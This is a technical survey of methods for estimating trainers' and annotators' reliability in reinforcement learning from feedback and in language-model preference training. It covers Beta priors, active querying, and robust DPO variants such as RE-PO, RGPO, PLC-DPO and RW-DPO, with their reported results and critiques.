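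Each trainer's reliability starts with a Beta(90, 10) prior, so one "right" from a new trainer multiplies an action's odds of being correct by 9.4. With four equally likely actions, this raises that action's probability from 0.25 to 0.76. The prior also reduces the problem with the first round of EM, because a label with an estimated 0.75 probability of being wrong lowers the trainer's mean reliability only from 0.900 to 0.894.

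This prior is strong, and it is wrong for most of the trainers. The four simulated trainers in the game experiments had consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Even if the agent knew every correct answer, it would need 200 labels from the trainer with consistency 0.3 to bring its mean estimate of that consistency down to one half. Until then, it would treat mostly wrong labels as good evidence. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, it would need only 15 labels. Erskine and colleagues don't report results with any other prior.

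The estimation itself was tested on Pac-Man, with true trainer consistencies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent that estimated consistency did well at all four values, while an agent that always assumed 0.8 did poorly at the other three. The best result came from assuming 0.8 when it was true, so estimation makes performance worse if the consistency is already known.

The method stores separate counts for every action in every state, which is feasible only when there are few states and actions. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz instead train a neural network on the labels and treat whether an action is truly optimal as a hidden variable. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

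### Asking about uncertain actions

Trainers cannot label every action, so after each episode Erskine and colleagues request labels only for the actions the agent is most uncertain about. They compute the probability p that an action is best from the labels so far and the agent's estimates of long-run reward. They assume that the error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

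The usual measure of uncertainty, entropy, is highest at p = 0.5. But with N possible actions, complete ignorance means p = 1/N. They therefore rescale p to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

and take the entropy of p′. With four actions, p = 0.25 now scores 1 bit and p = 0.5 scores 0.81, exactly the reverse of ordinary entropy.

The game experiments compare three agents: one without labels, one that requests labels for random actions from its own episodes, and one that uses entropy to choose which actions to request labels for. The figures are areas under the learning curve, where a larger area means faster learning, averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 episodes. Frozen Lake is a grid with holes to avoid. The researchers made one open map with several routes and three maps on which the agent must pass through narrower and narrower gates.

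| Environment | No labels | Random queries | Entropy queries | Gain from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 | 5% |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 | 0.3% |
| Frozen Lake, open | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 6% |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 0.8% |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 38% |

Labels helped in every environment, and on Frozen Lake the agent made no progress without them. Choosing the questions by entropy made no real difference on Taxi or on the easy lake. Erskine and colleagues suggest that where many routes succeed, several actions are about equally good, so the agent stays uncertain about choices that hardly matter. Results on the three gated maps support this, since the gain from using entropy grows as the routes narrow. The open map doesn't quite fit, because this explanation predicts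 that it would show the smallest gain of the four.

The model may add to the trouble in open environments, because it allows only one best action per state. If two actions are equally good, then under the model a trainer who approves of both must be wrong about one. Griffith and colleagues avoided this by subtracting ten points from the reward for any extra optimal action, but Erskine and colleagues used Taxi with its default settings.

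In the remaining task, the agent doses insulin for simulated people with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that US regulators accept in place of some preclinical trials. An existing insulin controller served as the expert, and five simulated trainers, with consistencies from 0.3 to 0.9, relayed its judgements with errors. The table gives the percentage of time that blood glucose was in the target range over all of training, with standard deviations across five runs.

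| Simulated patient | No labels | Random queries | Entropy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 ± 1.4 | 49.5 ± 1.6 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 ± 3.6 | 69.6 ± 1.9 | 75.6 ± 0.9 |
| Adult | 60.6 ± 4.3 | 80.4 ± 3.7 | 88.6 ± 1.7 |

In this experiment, entropy queries helped all three patients by 5 to 8 points, though having labels at all helped two to four times as much. These results support active querying but provide little evidence about the Beta prior, because both agents with labels used the same reliability model and the agent without labels had no trainers to rate. Only one test, on Pac-Man, compares estimated consistency with a fixed value. No human gave a label in any of the experiments.

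### Whom to ask, and when to stop

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* chooses both the question and the trainer, whereas Erskine and colleagues choose only the question. It puts one Beta distribution on the probability that a careful worker would label an item positive, which corresponds to the preference probability z, and another on each worker's accuracy. It aims to label as many items correctly as possible with a fixed number of labels.

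We assume for now that all workers are careful, the prior on each item is uniform, and one label remains. The gain in the table is the change in the probability that the currently favoured answer is right.

| Labels so far | Distribution | Gain if the next is positive | Gain if negative | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive | Beta(3, 1) | 1/16 | −3/16 | 0 |
| One of each | Beta(2, 2) | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
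| One positive | Beta(2, 1) | 1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |

The last label should go to the item with one of each. But looking only one step ahead fails when many labels remain. Once every item has a favoured answer, no single label can reverse one, so the expected gain is zero for every item. A program that breaks ties by taking the first item on the list would then label that item forever. The paper instead ranks items by the larger of the two possible gains, so every item can still be chosen. It proves that with careful workers, accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of labels grows.

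The same calculation can be used to choose which worker to ask. If a worker's mean accuracy is m, their label on the evenly split item has an expected gain of 3/16 × |2m − 1|. That is 0.15 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.04 at 60% and 0.08 at 30%, so the worker who is usually wrong is twice as useful as the one who is right 60% of the time. A newcomer and a veteran with the same mean have the same expected gain, although learning how reliable the newcomer is could also help with the rest of the labeling budget. Crowd-BT includes this benefit through its weight γ.

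Using a Beta(4, 1) prior on each worker's accuracy, the method was tested on 800 pairs of sentences, for which 164 workers had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. It reached its best accuracy, 92.05%, with 40% of the available labels. Accuracy fell slightly with more labels, probably because the dataset was fixed and the method was running out of workers to choose from. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) adapted the approach to comparisons. Its method chooses the pair and the worker that should most improve the agreement between the estimated and the true ranking.

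Methods for training reward models often choose which comparisons to ask about without considering who will answer. DUO, a 2025 method that Erskine and colleagues describe, picks comparisons that are informative, different from one another and close to the agent's current behaviour, regardless of the annotator. If a pair stays uncertain because its labels came from people who guess, such a method may keep sending it back to the same people.

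Asking only about uncertain cases also makes it harder to rate the trainers, because it leaves out the cases the agent is confident about, which can serve as golden questions. The agent can still compare the labels of trainers who judge the same uncertain action. Erskine and colleagues compare their query rules by the agent's performance and do not report which rule estimates the trainers' consistencies more accurately.

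When to stop buying labels depends on their cost. A label that would raise the probability of a right decision by 0.04 is worth buying if it costs less than 4% of what a wrong decision would. The budget paper instead assumes a fixed budget, on the grounds that any exchange rate between accuracy and money is subjective. A calculation that looks only one label ahead would also stop too early. It gives no value to another label for the item with a single positive label, although two more could easily change the answer.

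### Reversing an adversary's labels

Hosseini and colleagues use comparisons, and their agents learn the reward entirely from labels. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), learns the reward network together with each expert's rationality coefficient α_k, which they call trust. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to α_k is Δσ(−α_kΔ), so trust rises when a label agrees with the current rewards and falls when it disagrees. If an expert keeps disagreeing, α_k becomes negative, and from then on the expert's labels push the rewards toward the opposite preference.

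TTP passes each expert's trust α_k through a function that limits it to between −1 and 1, then divides by the largest absolute value among the experts. It has to fix the scale of trust this way because doubling every reward and halving every trust would otherwise leave the likelihood unchanged. A further weight reduces the influence of experts whose trust is near zero.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward differences and the trusts, up to an overall sign, if two conditions hold. A chain of comparisons must connect any two trajectories, and a chain of shared pairs with unequal rewards must connect the experts. Their experiments don't meet the second condition, because no two experts label the same pair. Only the reward network connects the experts in those experiments, so it has to generalize from one expert's pairs to another's.

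The policy experiments use simulated robots and four or five simulated experts. With three reliable experts and one who prefers the worse option, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time on a sweeping task. An agent with the true reward reached 100%, ordinary preference learning stayed near zero, and a method that filters out suspicious labels succeeded about half as often as TTP. On a running task, TTP scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. When the fourth expert guessed at random, the gaps were smaller.

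An adversary can be more useful than a guesser. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, an agent trained by two reliable experts, two guessers and one adversary scored 533. With a third guesser in place of the adversary, the score was 263. The group with the adversary produced the higher score in three of the four such pairs of groups.

The researchers also ran the Crowd-BT likelihood on the walking task, with the same reward network. The agent learned more slowly than with TTP, levelled off at about 850 compared with TTP's 950, and fell to about 700 near the end. But the simulated experts chose according to a rationality coefficient of 1, 0 or −1, which is the error model TTP assumes. Experts who sometimes misclick would be a fairer test of Crowd-BT.

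### When the agent misjudges a good trainer

A system that is confidently wrong lowers its estimate of the reliability of people who contradict it. It then gives less weight to the labels that would have corrected its mistake, so the mistake persists.

Suppose an agent gives the wrong action a probability of 0.9 in each of ten states. A trainer who has given no other labels correctly labels all ten actions "wrong". If these had been golden questions, the trainer's Beta(8, 2) prior would have become Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90. The alternating updates instead settle at about Beta(8.8, 11.2), with a mean of 0.44. Because the agent now expects the trainer to be wrong more often than right, it treats each "wrong" label as evidence for the action, and the probability it gives the wrong actions rises slightly to 0.92.

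A more concentrated prior reduces this problem. Starting from Beta(90, 10), the same ten labels leave the trainer's mean at 0.85, and the probability of the wrong actions falls from 0.90 to 0.60. This prior makes Erskine and colleagues' method slow to detect a bad trainer, but it also makes the method less likely to underrate a good one while the agent is still often wrong. Which effect matters more depends on how many labels each trainer will give and how wrong the agent is likely to be at the start.

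Another precaution is to start with every reward at zero and every trust at the same value, as TTP does. The first step is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, in which the majority determines the direction of the rewards. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with large random starting rewards, in 200 runs without a policy. With three reliable experts and one adversary, the learned rewards pointed in the right direction in every run from the zero start but in only 36% from the random one. With a guesser in place of the adversary, the figures were 100% and 18%. This is the best evidence that early errors can persist, because the labels came from the same kinds of expert and only the starting rewards differed. The danger is smaller with random rewards about as large as a neural network normally starts with, which still led to the right direction at least 92% of the time.

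However, with one reliable expert and three adversaries, no run that started from zero found the right direction, while 62.5% of those with a large random start did.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) combines several precautions against unreliable trainers in an agent whose only reward is its trainers' labels. The agent's trust in a trainer is (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), where α and β count the evidence for and against that trainer. This is the mean of the Beta posterior under a uniform prior. The system decides by vote at first, then shifts towards Bayes' rule with the estimated accuracies as evidence accumulates.

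The system also gives doubtful cases less weight. If it gives an answer a probability of 0.6, each trainer who agreed gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units of favourable evidence, and each who disagreed gains 0.2 units of unfavourable evidence. The mean-field update would also change the difference between the two counts by 0.2, but it would narrow the distribution as much as a full label does.

To test the aggregation, Guo and colleagues simulated 50 trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with about five answers to each. The combined rule was more accurate than voting or Bayes' rule alone in almost every setting. Voting did slightly better only when all the trainers were equally accurate and right less than 75% of the time. The combined rule's advantage was statistically significant in 487 of 900 comparisons.

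When the agent returns to an action that trainers have already labelled, the system recomputes the answer with the latest trust values and asks again with a probability equal to the remaining uncertainty. This probability also determines when it stops asking. In a 10 × 10 grid world with five trainers, this method produced better policies than asking only once whenever the trainers' mean accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.9. It also produced better policies than asking after every action, while using about a tenth of the labels. Only 38 of 100 tests against these alternatives were statistically significant.

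Asking again can correct errors the agent doubts, but the agent rarely asks again when it is confidently wrong. In the example with ten states, the agent gives its mistaken answers a probability of 0.92. Its doubt is then 1 − (0.92 − 0.08) = 0.16, so it would ask again on only 16% of later visits. Entropy queries have the same weakness.

The environment's reward, like known-answer questions, can correct a confident error that most trainers share. Yamagata and colleagues and Erskine and colleagues both use such a reward. As their agents gain experience, the learned values improve regardless of what the trainers say, and early misjudgements can fade. This may be why their estimates recover in simulation.

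Using the reward to rate trainers works only if the reward is right. People often give feedback because the programmed reward leaves out something they care about, and an agent that treats the reward as evidence would then rate them as less reliable for that feedback. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that when a trainer's estimated reliability is low, whoever runs the system should check the reward function as well as the trainer.

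## Annotator accuracy in the training of language models

The main methods for estimating annotators' accuracy while training a language model use point estimates rather than Beta posteriors. They store a current value of η for each annotator, or a small table of error rates, but not how much evidence supports these estimates. Other methods don't use the annotator's identity and assess each comparison separately.

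### Label confidence during training

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, applies expectation–maximization to the Crowd-BT likelihood, with a language model in place of item scores. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), Δ comes from the policy itself. Each training step has three parts:

1. For every label in the minibatch, compute the label confidence w from the current η and Δ.
2. Holding w fixed, take a gradient step on the loss −w log σ(Δ) − (1−w) log σ(−Δ).
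3. Move each annotator's η towards the average confidence of their labels in the minibatch: η ← (1−α)η + α × average w.

Suppose η is 0.9, α is 0.1 and the policy contradicts a label by a margin of 1. The confidence in the label is then 0.77. If this is the annotator's only label in the minibatch, η falls to 0.887. The exact maximization step would set η to the average confidence across all the annotator's labels. The moving average avoids recomputing those confidences after every change to the policy.

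One of the labels to which RE-PO assigned low confidence (0.037) comes from a prompt that asked the model to classify a text about a Korean film by giving only a number. Both answers gave the right number, but the one labelled better went on to invent a long series of further problems and solve them, several wrongly, while the other added only a short explanation. With η = 0.9, a confidence of 0.037 corresponds to a margin of about −5.5.

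### When the estimates converge

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges to an annotator's true accuracy from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning that the model's preference probabilities equal the true ones. Some of those probabilities must differ from one half. With the probabilities fixed, the expected log-likelihood is a strictly concave function of η, so it has a single maximum, and the updates converge to it.

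For example, suppose careful readers would prefer one answer in each pair with probability 0.9, the model assigns the same probability, and the annotator's accuracy is 0.8. The annotator then picks that answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Starting from η = 0.5, the updates give 0.69, 0.76, 0.78 and eventually 0.80.

If the model assigned the favoured answer a probability of only 0.75, the same labels would give an estimated annotator accuracy of 0.98, because the model would attribute most disagreements to close calls. With a probability of 0.99, the estimate would be 0.74. The estimate is therefore too high when the model is underconfident and too low when it is overconfident.

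The theorem covers the easier case, in which the true preferences are known. In training, the policy learns those preferences from the same labels it helps evaluate. At the start of DPO, every Δ is zero, so every w equals η and the accuracies don't change. If the policy later memorized its training labels, it would give each of them a high probability, and every η would approach 1.

Cao and colleagues tested the accuracy estimates with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and added errors to copies of a dataset. With either one or two simulated annotators, the estimated accuracies stayed close to the true ones as the error rate rose. The added errors were random, which matches the assumption in the likelihood.

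### Corrections with a fixed error rate

Two simpler methods use one error rate, ε, for the whole dataset. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, minimizes

−(1−ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

This is RE-PO's loss with every confidence frozen at 1−ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead minimizes

[−(1−ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1−2ε).

If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the average of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. The correction therefore works only if someone supplies the right ε.

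The table shows how strongly a label shifts the reward difference toward the labeled preference under each method, with ε = 0.1 or η = 0.9.

| Method | Δ = 4 | Δ = 0 | Δ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPO | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| RE-PO | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Label smoothing keeps the policy from becoming overconfident in a label, but a label that contradicts the policy still produces almost as large a gradient as under DPO. Robust DPO makes that gradient even larger. It corrects for wrong labels only on average, through the larger gradients from correct labels, so it cannot protect the policy from any particular wrong label. Of these methods, only RE-PO reduces the gradient from labels that look implausible.

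### Results with one virtual annotator

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on two datasets without annotator identities, treating all the labels as coming from a single virtual annotator. This simplification is valid because the likelihood is linear in η, so a mixed crowd is equivalent to one annotator with the crowd's average accuracy. However, the main results therefore do not test whether the method can tell annotators apart. They also do not involve human judgement, because reward models chose the better answers in both datasets.

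The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. In this test, a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and a correction offsets the model's bias toward long answers. IPO, SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO that use different loss functions.

| Loss | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama-3: standard | Llama-3: smoothing | Llama-3: RE-PO |
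|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | **35.5** | 40.8 | 41.3 | **44.1** |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | **32.9** | 43.6 | 40.3 | **48.3** |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | **30.4** | 44.5 | **48.1** | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | **28.5** | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | **40.1** |

RE-PO improved on the standard loss in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of them, with SimPO on Llama-3 and with CPO on Mistral. Robust DPO scored 28.1 and 37.3, below ordinary DPO on both models.

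The comparison with IPO changes the loss as well as adding RE-PO, so part of the 4.7-point gain on Llama-3 may come from the new loss. To apply RE-PO to any loss, Cao and colleagues define the probability of a preference as σ(L′ − L), where L is the loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite one. For DPO, this recovers the Bradley–Terry model. IPO's loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios and β the penalty weight, so the formula gives σ(2h/β). This is DPO's probability with a different multiplier on h, and it lacks the target margin of 1/(2β) that distinguishes IPO from DPO.

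The largest gain, from 28.5 to 35.5 for DPO on Mistral, depends heavily on the settings.

| Starting η (with α = 0.1) | Win rate | α (with starting η = 0.9) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 31.4 | 0.001 | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | 31.1 | 0.01 | 30.1 |
| 0.9 | 35.5 | 0.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.99 | 30.9 | 0.5 | 33.4 |
| | | 1 | 31.1 |

The seven other settings average 31.3, a gain of 2.8 points instead of 7.0. Some of the peak may be luck, since AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The starting value could also have a real effect, because it sets every label's confidence until the policy has learned enough to rank some pairs differently from their labels.

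RE-PO did less well in an outside test. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several methods with DPO trained on the same data, over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. RE-PO's average win rate was 49.2%, where 50% means no better than DPO. Cho and colleagues were testing a competing method, and they used one fixed recipe throughout, which may not suit RE-PO because it is so sensitive to its settings. Even so, RE-PO's advantage does not seem to carry over reliably to new conditions.

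### Separate accuracies for 227 annotators

The MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 response pairs and records which of its 227 annotators gave each label. When Cao and colleagues used a separate reliability parameter η for each annotator, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3. With a different language model as judge, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points.

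Most of the estimated accuracies were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. The tail appeared for every starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, but the main peak moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose. Under the theorem, the starting value should not matter, so these estimates had not converged to values determined by the labels alone. Cao and colleagues also did not train on MultiPref with one shared η, so the gain could come from the likelihood's general resistance to implausible labels, as in the main experiments, rather than from identifying careless annotators.

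Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, estimates annotator reliability before training, from the labels alone. It fits the Dawid–Skene model with three possible labels (A is better, B is better, or tie). Each annotator has a three-by-three table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, which can represent someone who often calls a tie when one answer is better. RGPO then finds the most probable true label for each pair, discards the ties, and trains on the rest. The policy does not affect the reliability estimates, but the method needs several labels per pair.

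RGPO also gives each pair a consensus weight. It first averages the diagonal of an annotator's confusion matrix to get a reliability score q. It then computes the q-weighted share of votes for each answer, leaving out ties. If H is the entropy of these shares in bits, the pair's loss is multiplied by

½[tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1],

where λ is a setting. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight can never fall below one half, so contested pairs keep considerable influence. The shares also give too much credit to bad annotators. Someone who picks one of the three labels at random has a q of about 1/3, and their vote counts for over 40% as much as that of someone with a q of 0.8.

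Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 without and with RGPO.

| Loss | MultiPref, Llama-3 | MultiPref, Qwen2.5 | HelpSteer2, Llama-3 | HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 49.1 | 30.3 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
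| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

Every win rate rose, but by at most 3 points except with SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, two of the twelve results got slightly worse. On HelpSteer2, RGPO sometimes only reduced the drop in score that training caused, since Qwen2.5 ended below its original 49.1 with all three losses.

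The HelpSteer2 dataset does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as a separate annotator. This gave six "annotators" with reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70. They found systematic differences between the positions, but one position may combine the work of many people. The gains on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that rating individual annotators helps.

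For DPO on MultiPref with Llama-3, removing the reliability estimation reduced the win rate from 38.3 to 35.8, close to the 35.6 of ordinary DPO. Removing the consensus weights reduced it only to 37.5, so most of the benefit came from the estimation step. That step also raised the share of pairs classified as ties from 12% to 29%, which removed many contested pairs from training. Discarding the pairs about which annotators had felt least confident gave a win rate of 36.1, which suggests that filtering by stated confidence isn't enough. A fairer control would give all annotators the same confusion matrix and discard as many pairs as the estimation step does.

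### Judging each comparison separately

Most preference datasets have neither several labels per pair nor annotator identities. PLC-DPO therefore relies on the policy's own margin for each pair. It subtracts a running average from the margin and divides by a running standard deviation, giving a score z. A high z is evidence that the label is correct, a low z that it is flipped, and a z near zero that the pair is a tie. PLC-DPO turns z into three weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the opposite label, and a loss that discourages any large margin. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the early margins contain little information.

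Subtracting the average can produce evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a label that the policy agrees with by a margin of 1 has z = −1, which counts as such evidence.

Over the 57 combinations, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and robust DPO came second with 55.5%. PLC-DPO's advantage depended on the errors in the data. On Nectar, one of the cleaner datasets, it won 50.0% before Cho and colleagues flipped any labels and 72.3% after they flipped 30%. The opponent was DPO trained on the same flipped labels, so part of that rise reflects how badly DPO did. In a separate ablation, removing the opposite-label loss reduced the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie loss reduced it only to 57.6%.

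The tie weight is meant to identify pairs whose preference probability z (not the z-score above) is near one half. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 0.090 where they were split and 0.100 where most called a tie. These averages are in the right order, but differences this small can hardly separate contested pairs from clear ones.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the Crowd-BT likelihood with a separate accuracy η_i for every comparison i. If these accuracies were unconstrained, any rewards could explain the labels, because η_i could be 1 wherever the policy agrees with the label and 0 wherever it doesn't. A penalty on −log η_i prevents this. It is zero at η_i = 1, rises with slope λ as η_i starts to fall, and gradually levels off.

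The rising part of the penalty is closely related to a Beta prior. The density of Beta(1+λ, 1) is proportional to η^λ, so its negative logarithm is −λ log η plus a constant, a penalty with constant slope λ. Luo and colleagues used a λ of about 1.34 in their language-model experiments, which corresponds to Beta(2.34, 1). If the policy is certain that a label is wrong, the likelihood is 1 − η_i, and multiplying it by this prior gives a most probable accuracy of 1.34/2.34 = 0.57. Because the penalty levels off, repeated updates lower this accuracy slightly, to 0.54. A suspicious label therefore loses most of its influence but is never reversed. Other settings allow the accuracy to reach 0, which reverses the label completely.

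This prior applies to each comparison separately, so it cannot carry information from one label to another. Under RE-PO, a label that the policy contradicts by a margin of 1 has a confidence of 0.87 if the annotator's accuracy is 0.95, but only 0.36 if the accuracy is 0.6. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO would treat the two labels alike.

### How many flipped labels can be found

Even when the true rewards are known, a single flipped label is hard to detect on close pairs, because it looks just like an ordinary disagreement. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward difference. That is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. Luo and colleagues prove that differences slightly above log n are enough to identify every flip among n comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, log n is about 10.

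In simulations with a linear reward, Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of labels, choosing only pairs with a true difference of at least 3.5.

| Method | Flipped labels found | Clean labels flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Mean-shift regression | 99% | 35% | 19% |

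PLC-DPO found nearly all the flipped labels but also flagged about one clean label in seven. RW-DPO and trimmed logistic regression, an older method that discards the labels that fit worst, were far more selective. When the flips included pairs with differences as small as 1.5, RW-DPO's detection rate fell to 70%.

Luo and colleagues also simulated errors that depend on a feature irrelevant to the true preference, as when an answer's formatting misleads annotators. Here they report how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, but no detection rates. The relative error, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, was 0.53 for RW-DPO, 0.54 for PLC-DPO, 0.56 for robust DPO and 0.67 for DPO. No method recovered the direction of the true preference when 40% of the labels were flipped.

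A likelihood with one error rate for all comparisons, which RE-PO uses with a single virtual annotator, did almost as well as RW-DPO. Its relative error was 0.530, compared with 0.526 for RW-DPO, and for random flips the figures were 0.385 and 0.381. Giving each comparison its own accuracy therefore improved the learned rewards very little in these simulations.

Finding flipped labels is much harder with a real language model. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the clean ones. Only 24% of the labels it flagged had been flipped when the flip rate was 10%, rising to half when the rate was 30%.

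Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO corrected flipped and clean labels in proportion to their numbers, as if at random. But in an earlier test by Cho and colleagues, with 20% of labels flipped, the average "flipped" weight was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest. Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights over training, while Luo and colleagues recomputed the corrections from the final model, which may explain part of the difference.

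Despite these weak detection results, both methods had good win rates against DPO trained on clean labels for the same two passes through the data. A reward model judged the answers.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, true rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, true rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
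| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO probably didn't get these win rates by learning people's preferences better. With 30% of labels flipped, their policies agreed with 61.2% and 61.0% of clean test labels, respectively, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for label smoothing, which had the lowest win rate. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. After one pass through the clean data, they had win rates of about 49% against two-pass DPO, compared with 38% for one-pass DPO. They may change the policy more in the same number of steps, which would raise the win rate whether or not they had identified the wrong labels.

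### What a Beta prior adds

RGPO gave some MultiPref annotators reliability scores below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these annotators had labelled very few pairs, so the scores were weak evidence of their ability. A Beta prior addresses the problem of estimating reliability from so few labels.

Write N for the number of an annotator's labels and S for the sum of their confidences. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the mean-field accuracy update gives Beta(a + S, b + N − S), whose mean can replace RE-PO's estimate:

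η = (a + S) / (a + b + N).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean, which has weight (a+b)/(a+b+N), and the average confidence S/N. Statisticians call the pull towards the prior mean shrinkage. The table uses a Beta(8, 2) prior to compare two annotators whose labels have an average confidence of one third.

| | 3 labels | 300 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of label confidences | 1 | 100 |
| Estimate without a prior | 0.33 | 0.33 |
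| Weight of the prior | 77% | 3% |
| Estimate with a Beta(8, 2) prior | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Without the prior, training would treat both annotators as usually wrong, and on a pair with equal rewards their next label would push the policy towards the answer they didn't choose. This makes sense for the annotator with 300 labels, but three labels are too few to justify it, since someone who is right 80% of the time gets at least two of three wrong about one time in ten. With the prior, the next label from the annotator with three labels still pushes the policy towards the answer they chose, with strength 0.19 compared with 0.30 for a new annotator.

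RE-PO's moving average already limits how far a few labels can move an annotator's estimated accuracy. If each label arrives in a different minibatch and α is 0.1, the starting value keeps 0.9³ = 73% of the weight after three labels, close to the Beta prior's 77%. But a long record does little to improve the estimate, because the latest 20 labels always have 88% of the weight. For an annotator with an accuracy of 0.8 whose right and wrong labels could be identified, the moving average would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.02 for an estimate using the Beta prior and 300 labels.

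The prior also matters for labels on pairs with equal rewards. For these labels, w equals η, so without a prior they would leave η unchanged. The prior makes repeated updates return η to the prior mean unless other labels provide evidence for a different value.

These benefits need only the mean of the Beta distribution, and they may not change the trained model much. Annotators with three labels contribute little to the loss, and MultiPref would average 46 labels per annotator even with one label per pair. The prior should matter more when many annotators give a few labels each. Running RE-PO on such a dataset with and without the prior would measure its effect.

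### Learning the prior from the annotators

Empirical Bayes estimates a and b from the annotators' own scores. Suppose many annotators each answer 20 golden questions, and their scores have a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.0218. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0073, so real differences in accuracy account for the remaining 0.0145. The Beta distribution with mean 0.80 and variance 0.0145 is Beta(8, 2). If the scores had varied no more than chance predicts, the estimated concentration would be infinite and every annotator would get the same estimated accuracy.

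In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested the same idea on a different property of annotators, how they use a rating scale. In the PRISM dataset, people rate answers from 0 to 100, and some give higher scores than others or use more of the scale. Raj modelled each person's rating as a linear function of a reward model's score, with a personal slope and offset. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, moves each person's slope and offset towards the average, and does so most for people whose own ratings give imprecise estimates.

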